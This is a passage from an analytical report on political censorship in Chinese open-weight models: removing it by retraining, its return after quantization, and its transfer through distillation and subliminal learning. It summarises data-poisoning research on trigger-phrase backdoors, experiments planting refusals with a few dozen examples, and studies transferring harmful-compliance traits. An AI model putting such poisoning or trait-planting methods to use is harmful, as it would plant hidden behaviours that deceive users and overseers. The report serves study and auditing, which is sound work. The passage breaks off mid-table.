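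Luria calls this proof that the weakness is in the weights. Since Hirundo ran the model itself, the weights were already the most likely source. The experiment doesn't establish the more interesting claim, that the political restrictions cause the weak code, because the retraining could have changed both independently. Hirundo also used only one programming task, which it chose from 11 because that task showed the clearest gap.

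#### When removal fails or comes undone

Retraining that works on one Qwen model may fail on the next. A hobbyist trained two generations of Qwen on the same data, according to results listed under FriendliAI's *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*. The Qwen3.6 version passed all 18 questions on Chinese politics. The Qwen3.8 version passed 12, up from 10 before training, and still failed questions about the Tiananmen crackdown and Falun Gong. Eighteen questions are too few to measure a failure rate, but the failures were consistent across three attempts. Interpretic AI and Nous Research had much more success with Qwen3.8, so its restrictions are probably harder to remove than Qwen3.6's but not permanent.

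A later user can also undo a successful removal by accident. Many people quantize large models, rounding the weights to a small set of values, to run them on cheaper hardware. Colville and colleagues note that this compression has brought restrictions back in some retrained Chinese models. A compressed copy of R1-1776, for example, gave restricted answers again.

Rounding is a possible explanation. Suppose the permitted values are 0.01 apart and retraining has raised each weight by 0.002. For about 80% of the weights, the old and new values round to the same number, so compression erases the change, while for the other 20% the change grows from 0.002 to 0.01. The average change survives, but the changes to individual weights become much noisier. A restriction that the original developer trained in heavily might withstand that noise better than a light correction added by retraining.

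A test of the full-size model therefore doesn't guarantee that a compressed copy will behave the same way. Anyone who downloads a supposedly unrestricted model in compressed form should repeat the political test on that copy.

### Who measured the improvement

Perplexity, Interpretic AI, Hirundo and Nous Research all reported improvements in models they published themselves. Hirundo has the most direct interest in the results, because it sells the treatment as "Westernization". A high "before" figure makes the problem look urgent, and a low "after" figure makes the product look effective.

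Even without bias, a company that writes both the training examples and the test will tend to cover the same subjects in both. Nous Research removed every training question that overlapped with its test, which prevents the model from repeating memorised answers. But the remaining training questions may still resemble the test questions more than either resemble what users ask, so the reported rates could understate those in everyday use.

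Interpretic AI avoided this problem by using questions that Pan and Xu had written for another purpose. Its scoring is harder to assess, because it published no paper or code and did not name the judge model. Even if every judgement was correct, 4 censored answers out of 113 are consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 9%. Interpretic AI also cautions that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct.

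Nous Research disclosed more about its scoring. It didn't tell the judge, Grok 4.7, which model had written an answer, and it required the judge to quote the phrase it labeled propaganda. However, the company compared the judge's grades with human grades on only 25 questions, and it used those same questions to revise the judge's instructions. It has published all 803 test questions, the required facts and the judge's instructions, so outsiders can repeat the measurement.

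The anoni.net community had found no independent replication of either Interpretic AI's or Hirundo's results by 1 November 2026. It would be fairly cheap to run all the retrained models on each other's tests in Chinese and English, with the same judge and some human coding. The large reductions are credible, but the exact percentages won't be until someone does this.

### Do official-line answers remain when refusals are gone?

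Colville and colleagues argue that developers often mistake removing refusals for removing political influence. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, some developers released "abliterated" copies, which they had modified to try to stop the model from refusing requests. These copies no longer declined to answer, but in tests, their answers still contained official framing.

This is to be expected from R1, because nearly all the restricted answers that Naseh and colleagues collected from it followed the official line. Removing every refusal and nothing else would have left those answers in place. For the same reason, the fact that a model now responds to every question does not show that it is "uncensored".

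Retraining that targets the content of answers can do better. Arete-27B is the most useful test because Nous Research scored facts and official framing separately. Each question had two to four required facts. The fact score ran from 0, if the model stated none of them or contradicted any, to 5, if it stated them all.

| Model | Fact score | Official account adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling (the teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3% |
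| Mistral Large 4 | 3.65 | 0.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |

Official framing almost disappeared from Arete's answers, so developers can remove most of it by training against it. The score for facts improved much less, from 2.32 to 2.98, and some of this gain may come from dropping the official account rather than from stating more facts. If all the answers that stopped adopting that account had originally scored 0 and then rose to Arete's average, they would account for about 0.63 of the 0.66-point increase. Some of them had stated the facts while endorsing the official account, so their contribution is smaller than that, but it could still be large.

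The facts missing from Arete's answers aren't necessarily evidence of a political restriction either. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model of similar size from a country without China's rules, scored lower than Arete and only slightly higher than the original Qwen. Small models often lack details, and an answer can omit a required fact because it is short. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 stated more facts than Arete but adopted the official account in 15% of its answers, so the number of facts a model states is partly separate from whether it adopts the official account.

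The claim therefore holds for methods that only remove refusals, but not for retraining that also covers what the model says in place of a refusal. The evidence for this broader retraining has one large gap. As PyTorchKR points out, all of Arete's training and test questions were in English, and Nous Research has published no results in Chinese, the language in which auditors have usually found the strongest restrictions.

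## Distillation when the training data includes restricted answers

Training a student model on restricted answers makes it more likely to produce such answers, so some transfer by this direct route is almost certain. The practical questions are how many restricted answers are needed for a noticeable effect and whether ordinary distillation data contain that many.

In the one controlled experiment, ten to thirty restricted answers in the training data were enough to pass the restriction on to the student model. Findings conflict on the six student models that DeepSeek published. One research team found almost no restriction in them, while two others found a great deal.

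### Adding Taiwan answers to a reasoning set

Naseh and colleagues started with 1,000 examples that other researchers had assembled for distilling reasoning ability. They added up to 30 questions about Taiwan, each with R1's restricted answer, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture in five passes. Then they asked the fine-tuned model 200 other questions about Taiwan and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each answer was restricted.

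With ten added answers, about 1% of the training examples, the student restricted 82% of the 200. With 30 added answers, about 3% of the examples, it restricted 191 (95.5%).

All of these added answers followed the official line. When the researchers replaced ten of them with the same refusal sentence, the rate rose from 82% to 98.5%, perhaps because a fixed sentence is easier to memorise. Choosing the ten questions from ten different subtopics instead of at random gave 84.5%, a gain of five questions out of 200 that could be due to chance.

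The added answers did little visible harm to the student's other abilities:

| Restricted answers added | Share of training examples | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | MATH 500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before fine-tuning | – | 16.7% | 33.8% | 77.0% |
| 0 | 0% | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 20.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 23.0% | 46.0% | 82.2% |
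| 10 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 16.7% | 43.0% | 82.8% |
| 30 | 2.9% | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the differences in that column mean little. On MATH 500, all six students with restricted answers scored below the one without, by about three points on average. The restricted answers may have slightly reduced math ability, or the student without them may have scored high by chance. The science scores differ in the opposite direction. A company that checked only benchmarks like these would not discover that its model had become unable to discuss Taiwan.

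The restriction also spread to questions from ten other sensitive categories, though less strongly than on Taiwan. On ordinary biology, chemistry and physics questions, the student increasingly answered without first writing out any reasoning. It had apparently learned from R1 to skip the reasoning as well as to repeat the official line. The science answers weren't necessarily wrong, but a reasoning model that sometimes skips its reasoning would probably attract attention.

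### From 1,000 examples to 800,000

DeepSeek trained its six student models on about 800,000 samples. Matching the experiment would take about 8,000 to 23,000 restricted answers if the effect depends on their share of the training data, or ten to thirty if it depends on their absolute number.

The earlier approximation for a training step helps here. Suppose a set contains n restricted answers and N ordinary ones, and that training goes through it E times in batches of B examples, with step size η. Let *a* be the amount by which one restricted example raises R, the log-probability of a restricted answer, and *b* the amount by which one ordinary example lowers it, both per unit of step size. Then, roughly,

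ΔR ≈ (ηE / B) (n·a − N·b)

If the ordinary examples have no bearing on politics, *b* is close to zero and only n matters. If they weaken the restriction at all, the ratio of n to N matters too, and in a very large set a tiny effect per example is enough to cancel the restricted examples. To cancel 30 restricted examples, each of 1,000 ordinary examples would have to undo 3% of what one restricted example adds, compared with only about 0.004% if there were 800,000.

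The best evidence that the number of restricted answers matters comes from research on data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. The same was true in pretraining. A hundred planted documents were too few, but 250 were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

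The word "Taiwan" may work like a trigger, but the analogy is imperfect. An artificial trigger phrase doesn't appear in the clean data, so no clean example trains the model to respond to it normally. A general training set, however, may well contain ordinary answers about China, or at least direct answers to questions about history. When Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned model on clean text, the effect slowly weakened, which suggests that *b* is small but not zero. Going from 1,000 examples to 800,000 is also an 800-fold increase, far beyond the range of clean data in their pretraining tests. Thirty restricted answers might therefore have little effect in a set that large, while a few hundred would probably still matter. Repeating the Taiwan experiment with 10,000 and 100,000 ordinary examples would test this guess and take fairly little compute.

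Restricted answers can also enter a training set whose questions aren't about politics. In the finance test described earlier, where 18 refusals remained among 23,736 answers, the main trigger was the name of a Chinese leader in the source documents. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* reports that three DeepSeek models each refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. At the test's overall refusal rate, 800,000 finance answers would include about 600 refusals. But these would probably cluster on a few documents, and a student model might learn only to refuse questions about Moutai.

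### The student was Chinese too

The Taiwan experiment was small, but its choice of student model is a more serious weakness. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes from Alibaba and already had political restrictions, so training it on R1's answers may have revived old behaviour instead of adding new behaviour.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains a pretrained model until its internal activity on harmless text matches that of the assistant version, then looks for subjects on which the two still differ. The two versions of Qwen2.5 differed more on sensitive Chinese subjects than on any other group, while those of Meta's Llama 2 differed less on them than on the average harmless subject. Alibaba's later training evidently changed how Qwen2.5 processes these subjects in particular, and a student model built on Qwen2.5 starts with that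 change.

At least part of what the student learned was new. The refusal sentence in the 98.5% result came from R1, and ten examples were enough to make the student use it for nearly every question about Taiwan. But Qwen may already have had an internal signal for sensitive Chinese subjects, and the examples may only have linked that signal to a new response. The spread to other sensitive categories fits this explanation, but it would also fit a student that generalised from the Taiwan examples without an existing signal. A student without such a signal might need many more examples.

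Repeating the experiment with a Llama student would help separate the two explanations. Another option would be to keep Qwen as the student and add official-line answers about a country whose government Chinese developers have no reason to protect. If 30 of those answers worked just as well, a revived restriction could not be the explanation.

### Three tests of DeepSeek's published students

DeepSeek's six published student models, four built on Qwen and two on Llama, provide a test at a realistic scale. The test isn't controlled, because outsiders can't see how many restricted answers the 800,000 training samples contained.

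Naseh and colleagues gave all six students the 10,030 questions that R1 had restricted. Each student restricted between 0.15% and 0.30% of its answers, or about 15 to 30. Most of these concerned the Tiananmen massacre. One student, asked how questions about Tiananmen Square affected "virtual citizen credits", identified itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning section and then gave R1's stock refusal. The researchers thought it plausible that some restricted answers had been in the distillation data, but did not reach a conclusion.

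Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, got very different results from three of the same models. They used 1,455 questions from two public collections on subjects likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party, along with 513 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. They searched the answers for refusal phrases and counted how often a model skipped its reasoning.

| Student | Refused: sensitive | Refused: harmful | Refused: harmless | Skipped reasoning: sensitive | Skipped reasoning: harmless |
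|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 25.0% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 59.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 32.4% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 75.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 43.6% | 25.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 1.6% |

All three models refused sensitive political questions more often than openly harmful requests. In a third or more of the answers to sensitive questions, the model skipped its reasoning but used no refusal phrase. Those answers often sided with the Chinese government, especially on questions that challenged its territorial claims.

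In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested the larger Llama-based student, which has 70 billion weights. They searched for topics that the model refuses instead of using a fixed list of questions. To do this, they wrote the opening words of the model's reasoning, for example that it remembered the full list of topics it should avoid, and let the model continue. Each topic it named started another round. The researchers then checked each topic with six ordinary requests and counted it as forbidden if the model refused at least half.

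The student refused topics in every listed China-related category, including Taiwan and Tibet, protests, the COVID-19 pandemic and censorship. The original Llama-3.3-70B answered in all these categories. Asking the student which topics it refused didn't reveal the political ones.

### Why the results differ by a factor of 100

The 7B Qwen student restricted 0.29% of its answers in one test and refused 32% in another. Both teams used the same published weights, so the difference can't be due to the choice of model.

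The choice of questions explains some of this. Naseh and colleagues removed every question that an American model flagged as harmful. Cyberey and Evans did not, and one of their two question sets is probably a version of the set in which o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the prompts. Some of the students' refusals may therefore have been ordinary caution. But if caution were the only cause, the students should have refused openly harmful requests at least as often, and they refused them less often. Caution also doesn't explain why the models skipped their reasoning on most sensitive questions but almost never on harmful ones.

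Scoring also explains part of the difference between the results. Naseh and colleagues looked for R1's own refusals and template-like answers, so they would probably have missed a student model that reasoned normally and then gave a mildly slanted answer in its own words. The researchers looking for forbidden topics recorded a topic after as few as three refusals out of six, so their result shows how widely the restrictions extend but not how often a user would encounter them.

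The main cause is probably a formatting detail. Before a DeepSeek student answers, the software adds a marker that opens the reasoning section. Cyberey and Evans ended their prompts at this marker and let the model continue. The model reasoned if it wrote a single line break next, but closed the section immediately if it wrote a blank line. DeepSeek advises users to add both the marker and the line break themselves, which forces the model to reason. Naseh and colleagues don't specify how their prompts ended, but they did follow DeepSeek's advice on another setting. If they also followed it here, they would have disabled much of the restriction.

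Their own results fit this explanation. Forcing R1 to start reasoning bypassed its restrictions on nearly 98% of the same questions. Almost all the restricted answers they found in the students contained some reasoning followed by a refusal, a pattern R1 seldom produces. Answers with no reasoning, the usual pattern in R1, made up at most 0.07% for any student.

If this is right, the low figures reflect how the students behave with the recommended settings, and the high ones reflect what is in their weights. A company that deploys such a student with the recommended opening may see almost no restrictions until a software update changes the formatting. To confirm the explanation, someone would have to run all six students on both sets of questions, with and without the added line break, and score all the answers the same way.

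### What the Llama-based students add

The two Llama-based students are the cleanest natural test, because their base is American.

On this test, the 70-billion-parameter student very probably inherited restrictions from DeepSeek's data. It refused to answer questions on subjects that Llama will discuss. Its refusals also typically had an empty reasoning section, like R1's, followed by R1's stock sentence almost word for word. A Llama model is very unlikely to produce that sentence on its own, so DeepSeek's training samples must have included it. Rager and colleagues caution that their method can't distinguish deliberate training from accidental generalisation, so DeepSeek's intentions remain uncertain, but this doesn't make Meta a more likely source of the restrictions.

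A version of this student that Perplexity retrained to remove the restrictions supports the same conclusion. At full precision, it refused none of ten groups of China-related topics, but after compression to 8 bits, it refused all ten. The restrictions had evidently survived the retraining in the weights of a model that began as Llama.

Other tests found less restriction in distilled models. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) scored several models for political bias. R1 scored highest, largely because it answered questions about subjects like Tiananmen Square with nationalistic templates. A Llama-based model distilled from DeepSeek scored 0.246, close to Claude Opus at 0.238. Its most biased answers came mostly from prompts with strongly partisan wording, as did those of the American models. If its answers on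 China had been as restricted as R1's, they should have stood out too.

The choice of base model also seems to matter. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested DeepSeek's distilled models on a Chinese benchmark that includes questions about violations of official values. The 32B Qwen-based model was the best of them at refusing such questions when it should. The 70B Llama-based model was the best at answering the ones it should answer, but the worst at refusing risky questions overall. DeepSeek trained both on the same data, so the difference presumably comes from the base models. However, the benchmark covers general safety, so this is only indirect evidence about political restrictions.

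*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* found that Llama 3.1, the base of the smaller student, itself refuses some political prompts with hardly any malicious content. So a refusal by that student is weaker evidence of transfer unless someone also tests the original Llama on the same question, as Rager and colleagues did for the larger student.

The tests make it likely that the direct route worked in at least one student built on an American base model, but they don't establish how strong the effect was. cgorlla reported that in CTGT's 2026 test, which used a newer teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the student kept the behaviour of its American base. That result doesn't contradict the Taiwan experiment, because CTGT's training data was about finance.

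### Filtering restricted answers out of the data

The obvious remedy is to remove restricted answers before training, which developers already do to some extent. The American chipmaker Nvidia audited data it had collected from other models and found that the reasoning and final answers of some teacher models occasionally promoted "nationalistic narratives" or implicitly sided with political entities. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company removed every example that matched certain text patterns, such as phrases beginning "our nation" or "our party".

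Such patterns catch only answers that use the expected words. The official-line answer about Taiwan that R1 gave Naseh and colleagues contains no phrase like "our nation", "our party" or "our values", so those patterns alone would have missed it. They would also have missed R1's stock refusal. Nvidia's full list may be longer, but any list will miss wordings that nobody thought to include.

A search for refusal phrases would find the identical refusals that worked best in the Taiwan experiment, but it would miss most of what R1 produces on restricted subjects. Human readers in Frank's study classed 78% of a DeepSeek-R1 model's Chinese answers to sensitive questions as propaganda and found factual errors in 34%.

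Some filters that developers use for other reasons would also remove some restricted answers. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a training set for command-line tasks built with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher. The developers dropped answers that revealed the teacher's identity or contained Chinese characters. The identity rule would have removed the student's reply about "virtual citizen credits", but neither rule would remove an answer that gives the official line in plain English. The developers also experimented with keeping only answers that passed automatic tests. Such a test would remove a refusal to answer a finance question, because a refusal never gives the right number, but it couldn't check an answer about Taiwan's status, because there is no answer key for that question.

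For a teacher that behaves like R1, a better filter may be to discard every answer with an empty reasoning section. Figures from Cyberey and Evans give a rough estimate of what this would remove. In their three students, between 95% and 99% of the refusals on sensitive questions skipped the reasoning. The filter would also remove many official-line answers, but only 2% to 3% of the answers to harmless questions. These figures come from the students, not from R1 itself, and the filter would miss official-line answers that a teacher reaches by reasoning, as some of Nvidia's teachers evidently did. The estimate also doesn't cover how a student trained on the remaining data would behave.

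If the number of restricted answers matters more than their share of the data, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Suppose a set of 800,000 answers includes 2,000 restricted ones, and a filter catches 98% of those. The remaining 40 make up only about 0.005% of the data, but 30 were enough in the Taiwan experiment.

Replacing the restricted answers with accurate ones is therefore probably safer than deleting them. In the formula above, deletion only reduces *n*, while replacement also increases *b*, because accurate answers train the student directly against the restrictions, including any that its base model already had. A trainer could get these answers by sending the sensitive questions to a different teacher and using DeepSeek only for the rest.

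The trainer can also collect fewer restricted answers. Data from Amazon's copy of R1, which didn't stand out in the audit by Arbabi and Kerschbaum, would probably contain fewer of them than data from DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek's service would provide no answers to copy on the few topics that Qiu and colleagues found it blocked completely.

Even a filter that removed every visible trace of the restrictions from the training data might not stop a student model from learning them. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher model's behaviors still transferred to its students after filtering, although those behaviors concerned how AI agents act rather than what they say about politics.

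## Distillation when the training data leaves the restricted topics out

A student model trained only on a restricted teacher's finance answers probably won't acquire the teacher's political restrictions, at least if the two have different base models. In the main test, by CTGT, none of DeepSeek's political restriction showed up in an American student. But broader training data may transfer them. In another experiment, a small Llama student trained on about 20,000 of a Qwen model's everyday answers began denying documented facts about China, although almost none of those answers concerned China.

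### Subliminal learning

Finance data is worth testing because of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in July 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed everything except numbers and separators. A student fine-tuned on the sequences then favoured the same animal. *AI Model Distillation Safety*, an overview by the security company Penligent, reports that traits also passed through code and mathematical reasoning, and that neither human inspection nor classifiers reliably detected them in the data.

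Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical argument based on a shared starting point, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and fine-tuning then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For a given input, such as the start of a number sequence, let g list how much one of the model's outputs changes as each weight increases. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about g · d. A training step of size η that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

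Δθ = η (g · d) g

The part of this change that lies along the teacher's own shift is proportional to

Δθ · d = η (g · d)²

Because a square can't be negative, each example, whatever its topic, either moves the student in the same general direction as the teacher's fine-tuning or has no effect in that direction. Since the shift d gave the teacher its trait, moving along d tends to give the student the trait too.

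The argument fails if the student has a different base model. The difference between the two outputs then reflects every difference between the models, and the student has a different g, so some examples push one way and some the other. Even with a shared base, the argument applies only to small changes and doesn't show how large the effect will be.

For a political restriction, d is the change that the developer's later training made to the pretrained model. The argument therefore applies best when the student is built on the pretrained version of its own teacher, as with a Qwen student and a Qwen teacher. It applies less well to a Qwen student with a DeepSeek teacher, because the two start from different pretrained models even though both are Chinese.

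### How much depends on a shared base

Later experiments mostly support the argument. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a failed attempt to pass a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between Qwen and OLMo, an American open-weight model, in either direction using only number sequences. An OLMo student with a dog-loving Qwen teacher chose dogs 13.2% of the time, up from 11.9% before training, while the student of a tiger-loving teacher chose tigers less often than before training.

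*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that the teacher and student must share a starting point. Odd patterns in the numbers can pass a preference to the student only if its internal structure links the two in the same way as the teacher's.

Tang and colleagues found exceptions. They trained thousands of small students under many settings and counted a student as affected if it favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

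| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median increase among those affected | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

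Transfer is far more common and usually much stronger when the models share a starting point, but it can happen without one. Most of these models had only 160 million weights, so the percentages may not hold for the models that companies use.

The signal in the numbers can be fairly simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had begun a sequence with each number. In one family of models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, but in OLMo only 5% to 36% did. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced the effect to a few tokens, at the rare points where teachers with different traits would have written different things. In both cases, a filter that looks for suspicious content would find none.

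### Measuring how much gets through

The experiments with animals show that a trait can pass through unrelated data, but a company also needs to know how much of the trait passes. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured this for a more serious trait, willingness to comply with harmful requests. They created teachers from Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 by weakening, to several different degrees, the internal signal that makes each model refuse. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each altered teacher's answers to harmless prompts, drawn from a set of 1,000. A control student learned from the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

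The researchers then put 100 harmful requests to every model. Their transfer ratio is

τ = (student's unsafe rate − control student's unsafe rate) / (altered teacher's unsafe rate − original teacher's unsafe rate)

so 0 means that nothing passed on and 1 means that everything did.

| Strength of alteration | None (control) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 teacher, unsafe rate | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
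| Llama 2 student, unsafe rate | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama 2, τ | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher, unsafe rate | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 student, unsafe rate | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5, τ | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Llama 2 students stayed safe until their teacher was answering nearly every harmful request, and then picked up a quarter to a third of the teacher's change in behavior. Qwen2.5 students picked up about a third even from a mildly altered teacher. The researchers suggest that Llama 2's original safety training resisted the new signal more strongly than Qwen2.5's did, but they didn't test this.

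These ratios are probably close to a worst case for political restrictions, because every student had exactly the same base model as its teacher. Also, a teacher that has lost its refusals may answer even harmless prompts slightly more compliantly, and a student could copy that directly. A refusal to discuss Taiwan has no such obvious counterpart in an answer about cooking.

### Taking the teacher's name but not its politics

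Some traits do pass easily between unrelated models. In another 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned open models on answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing any that mentioned an AI model or its developer. A pretrained OLMo model identified itself as Claude in 2.8% of its answers after training on text written by people, but in 52.8% after training on Claude's answers.

This is probably not the subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues described. Recent pretraining text contains many conversations with well-known chatbots, so a model can learn to associate Claude's style with its name. When the researchers rewrote the answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect nearly vanished in two of the three models they tested.

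A large Qwen model trained on Claude's answers called itself Claude about 40% of the time, but it still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers to one question. This shows that Qwen's restriction survives a change of style. Because the teacher was unrestricted and the student restricted, the test doesn't show whether a restricted teacher can affect an unrestricted student.

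### CTGT's finance experiment

In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), published on 29 July, CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into a student model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to improve the student's financial reasoning and then see whether its answers about China had changed.

The training differed from ordinary distillation. According to cgorlla, the software found the step where the student first went wrong on a finance problem and inserted a hint there. The student then trained on about the next 100 tokens of the corrected solution. For comparison, another copy of the student learned from hints it had written itself. Penligent reports that the two copies were meant to differ only in who wrote the hints, although Yu and colleagues say one was trained on "DeepSeek's continuations". If Penligent is right, very little text by DeepSeek entered the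 training.

CTGT built LineageEval, a public test with 152 matched pairs, to measure how models handle political topics. Half the pairs cover core political subjects, such as Tiananmen Square paired with Gwangju, where South Korean troops killed protesters in 1980. The other half cover politically sensitive economic events. One pair matches frozen deposits at village banks in Henan with the losses that Cyprus imposed on bank depositors.

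Four judge models, from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored each answer from 0 to 100. DeepSeek's answer about the famine during the Great Leap Forward blamed the weather and mismanagement and declined to give a death toll, and the judges scored it 35, 30, 40 and 8. Its answer about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine, named Stalin and gave a toll of three to five million, and the judges scored it 72, 90, 90 and 74. LineageEval subtracts each average from 100 to get a restriction score, here 71.75 and 18.5, so the gap for this pair is 53.25. A human reviewer's scores of 20 and 75 would give a gap of 55.

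The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.948 with 96 human scores. The judges could still score consistently too high, but this would cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other.

The table gives the results for the core political pairs. Yu and colleagues calculated the gaps only from pairs with two valid answers, so a gap doesn't always equal the difference between the two averages.

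| Model | Sensitive questions | Control questions | Gap | Valid pairs, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, original | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 | 74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 | 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 | 73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 28.35 | 30.32 | +3.74 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, taught by itself | 28.02 | 29.58 | −3.16 | 33 |

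The share of the restriction that carried over is

share = (student's gap − base's gap) / (teacher's gap − base's gap)

For the student taught by DeepSeek, the share is (−1.39 − 0.43) / (45.45 − 0.43), or about −4%. It is negative because the student came out slightly less restricted than its base, probably by chance. Across all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was 32.02 and the three 120B models' gaps were between 2.58 and 3.94, so the share was at most about 5% in either direction.

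cgorlla's summary, that every student was within 1 point of its base, is a little too strong. The student taught by DeepSeek moved by 1.8 points and the 20B student by 6.9. More than half of the 20B models' pairs were invalid, so the larger figure means little. It also has nothing to do with DeepSeek, which taught only one of the three students. The evidence on transfer therefore comes from a single student.

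### How far the result reaches

The experiment could have detected a large transfer. If a quarter of the teacher's restriction had carried over, as it did with Llama 2 in Konig and colleagues' study, the student's gap would have been about 12 points.

It was less suited to detecting a restriction on one or two subjects. CTGT later ran LineageEval on the model Ox Alpha, whose average gap was only 7.42 points. According to Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes on research, seven of the 75 topics accounted for nearly all of that average, so the gap on those seven must have averaged about 79 points. In CTGT's distillation experiment, a student that had learned to avoid a single topic this strongly would have raised its average by only about 1 point, so the results for individual topics matter as much as the mean.

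The training was also very light. Penligent counts 176 examples built on the student's own attempts and 181 further fine-tuning answers, none with sensitive content about China. Using a small set doesn't necessarily prevent transfer. Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the usual transfer from a few hundred distinct texts, but their students trained on each text many times and learned from the teacher's full probabilities.

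DeepSeek's hints were no better than the student's own. In three training runs, the student taught by DeepSeek answered between 82.4% and 84.0% of 238 finance questions correctly, and the self-taught one between 81.9% and 83.6%. The difference in each run was one or two questions. If the student picked up no detectable skill from DeepSeek, it is less surprising that it didn't pick up DeepSeek's politics either. A stronger test would use a task on which the teacher clearly improves the student, such as a type of programming that the student can't yet do.

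CTGT also has a commercial interest. It makes customised models for financial companies, and its founder told Semafor that companies in regulated industries were "stuck in paralysis" over Chinese models. A reassuring result could help CTGT with such customers, although it doesn't use Chinese models in the products it sells. CTGT published the questions, answers, scores and code, so others can check the scoring. But Penligent notes that CTGT withheld the trained versions used in the main comparison, so outsiders can't test them thoroughly on new questions.

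### Was the result obvious?

Several readers of cgorlla's post objected that the result was obvious, because the student was trained only on finance problems and had no chance to learn about Chinese politics.

The objection is wrong as a general principle. The number sequences contained nothing about animals either, and the harmless prompts contained no harmful requests. The objection is stronger against this experiment, because the teacher and student had different base models and existing theory already predicted little transfer. cgorlla accepts that CTGT expected the result. It was still useful to check the prediction on a large model with a restriction that a developer had built in, since most earlier evidence came from small models with artificial traits.

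The prediction was also less reliable than it looked. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher and Meta's pretrained Llama-3.2-3B as the student. Like CTGT's pair, the teacher and student had different base models. The teacher answered 20,000 general prompts of the kind that developers use to train assistants. A classifier found only four prompts that were sensitive for China, and Conmy removed them.

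Conmy then asked each model the 90 questions that Casademunt and colleagues had written about sensitive Chinese subjects, and measured the share of documented facts it actively denied. The teacher denied about 44%, the untrained Llama about 1% and the student about 35%. By the formula above, the share carried over is (35 − 1) / (44 − 1), or about 79%.

The two shares aren't directly comparable, because CTGT scored how informative an answer was and Conmy counted false denials. But a difference between −4% and 79% is too large to put down to scoring. Since neither pair shared a base, different bases can't be the whole explanation of CTGT's result. The experiments also differed in other ways:

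| | CTGT | Conmy |
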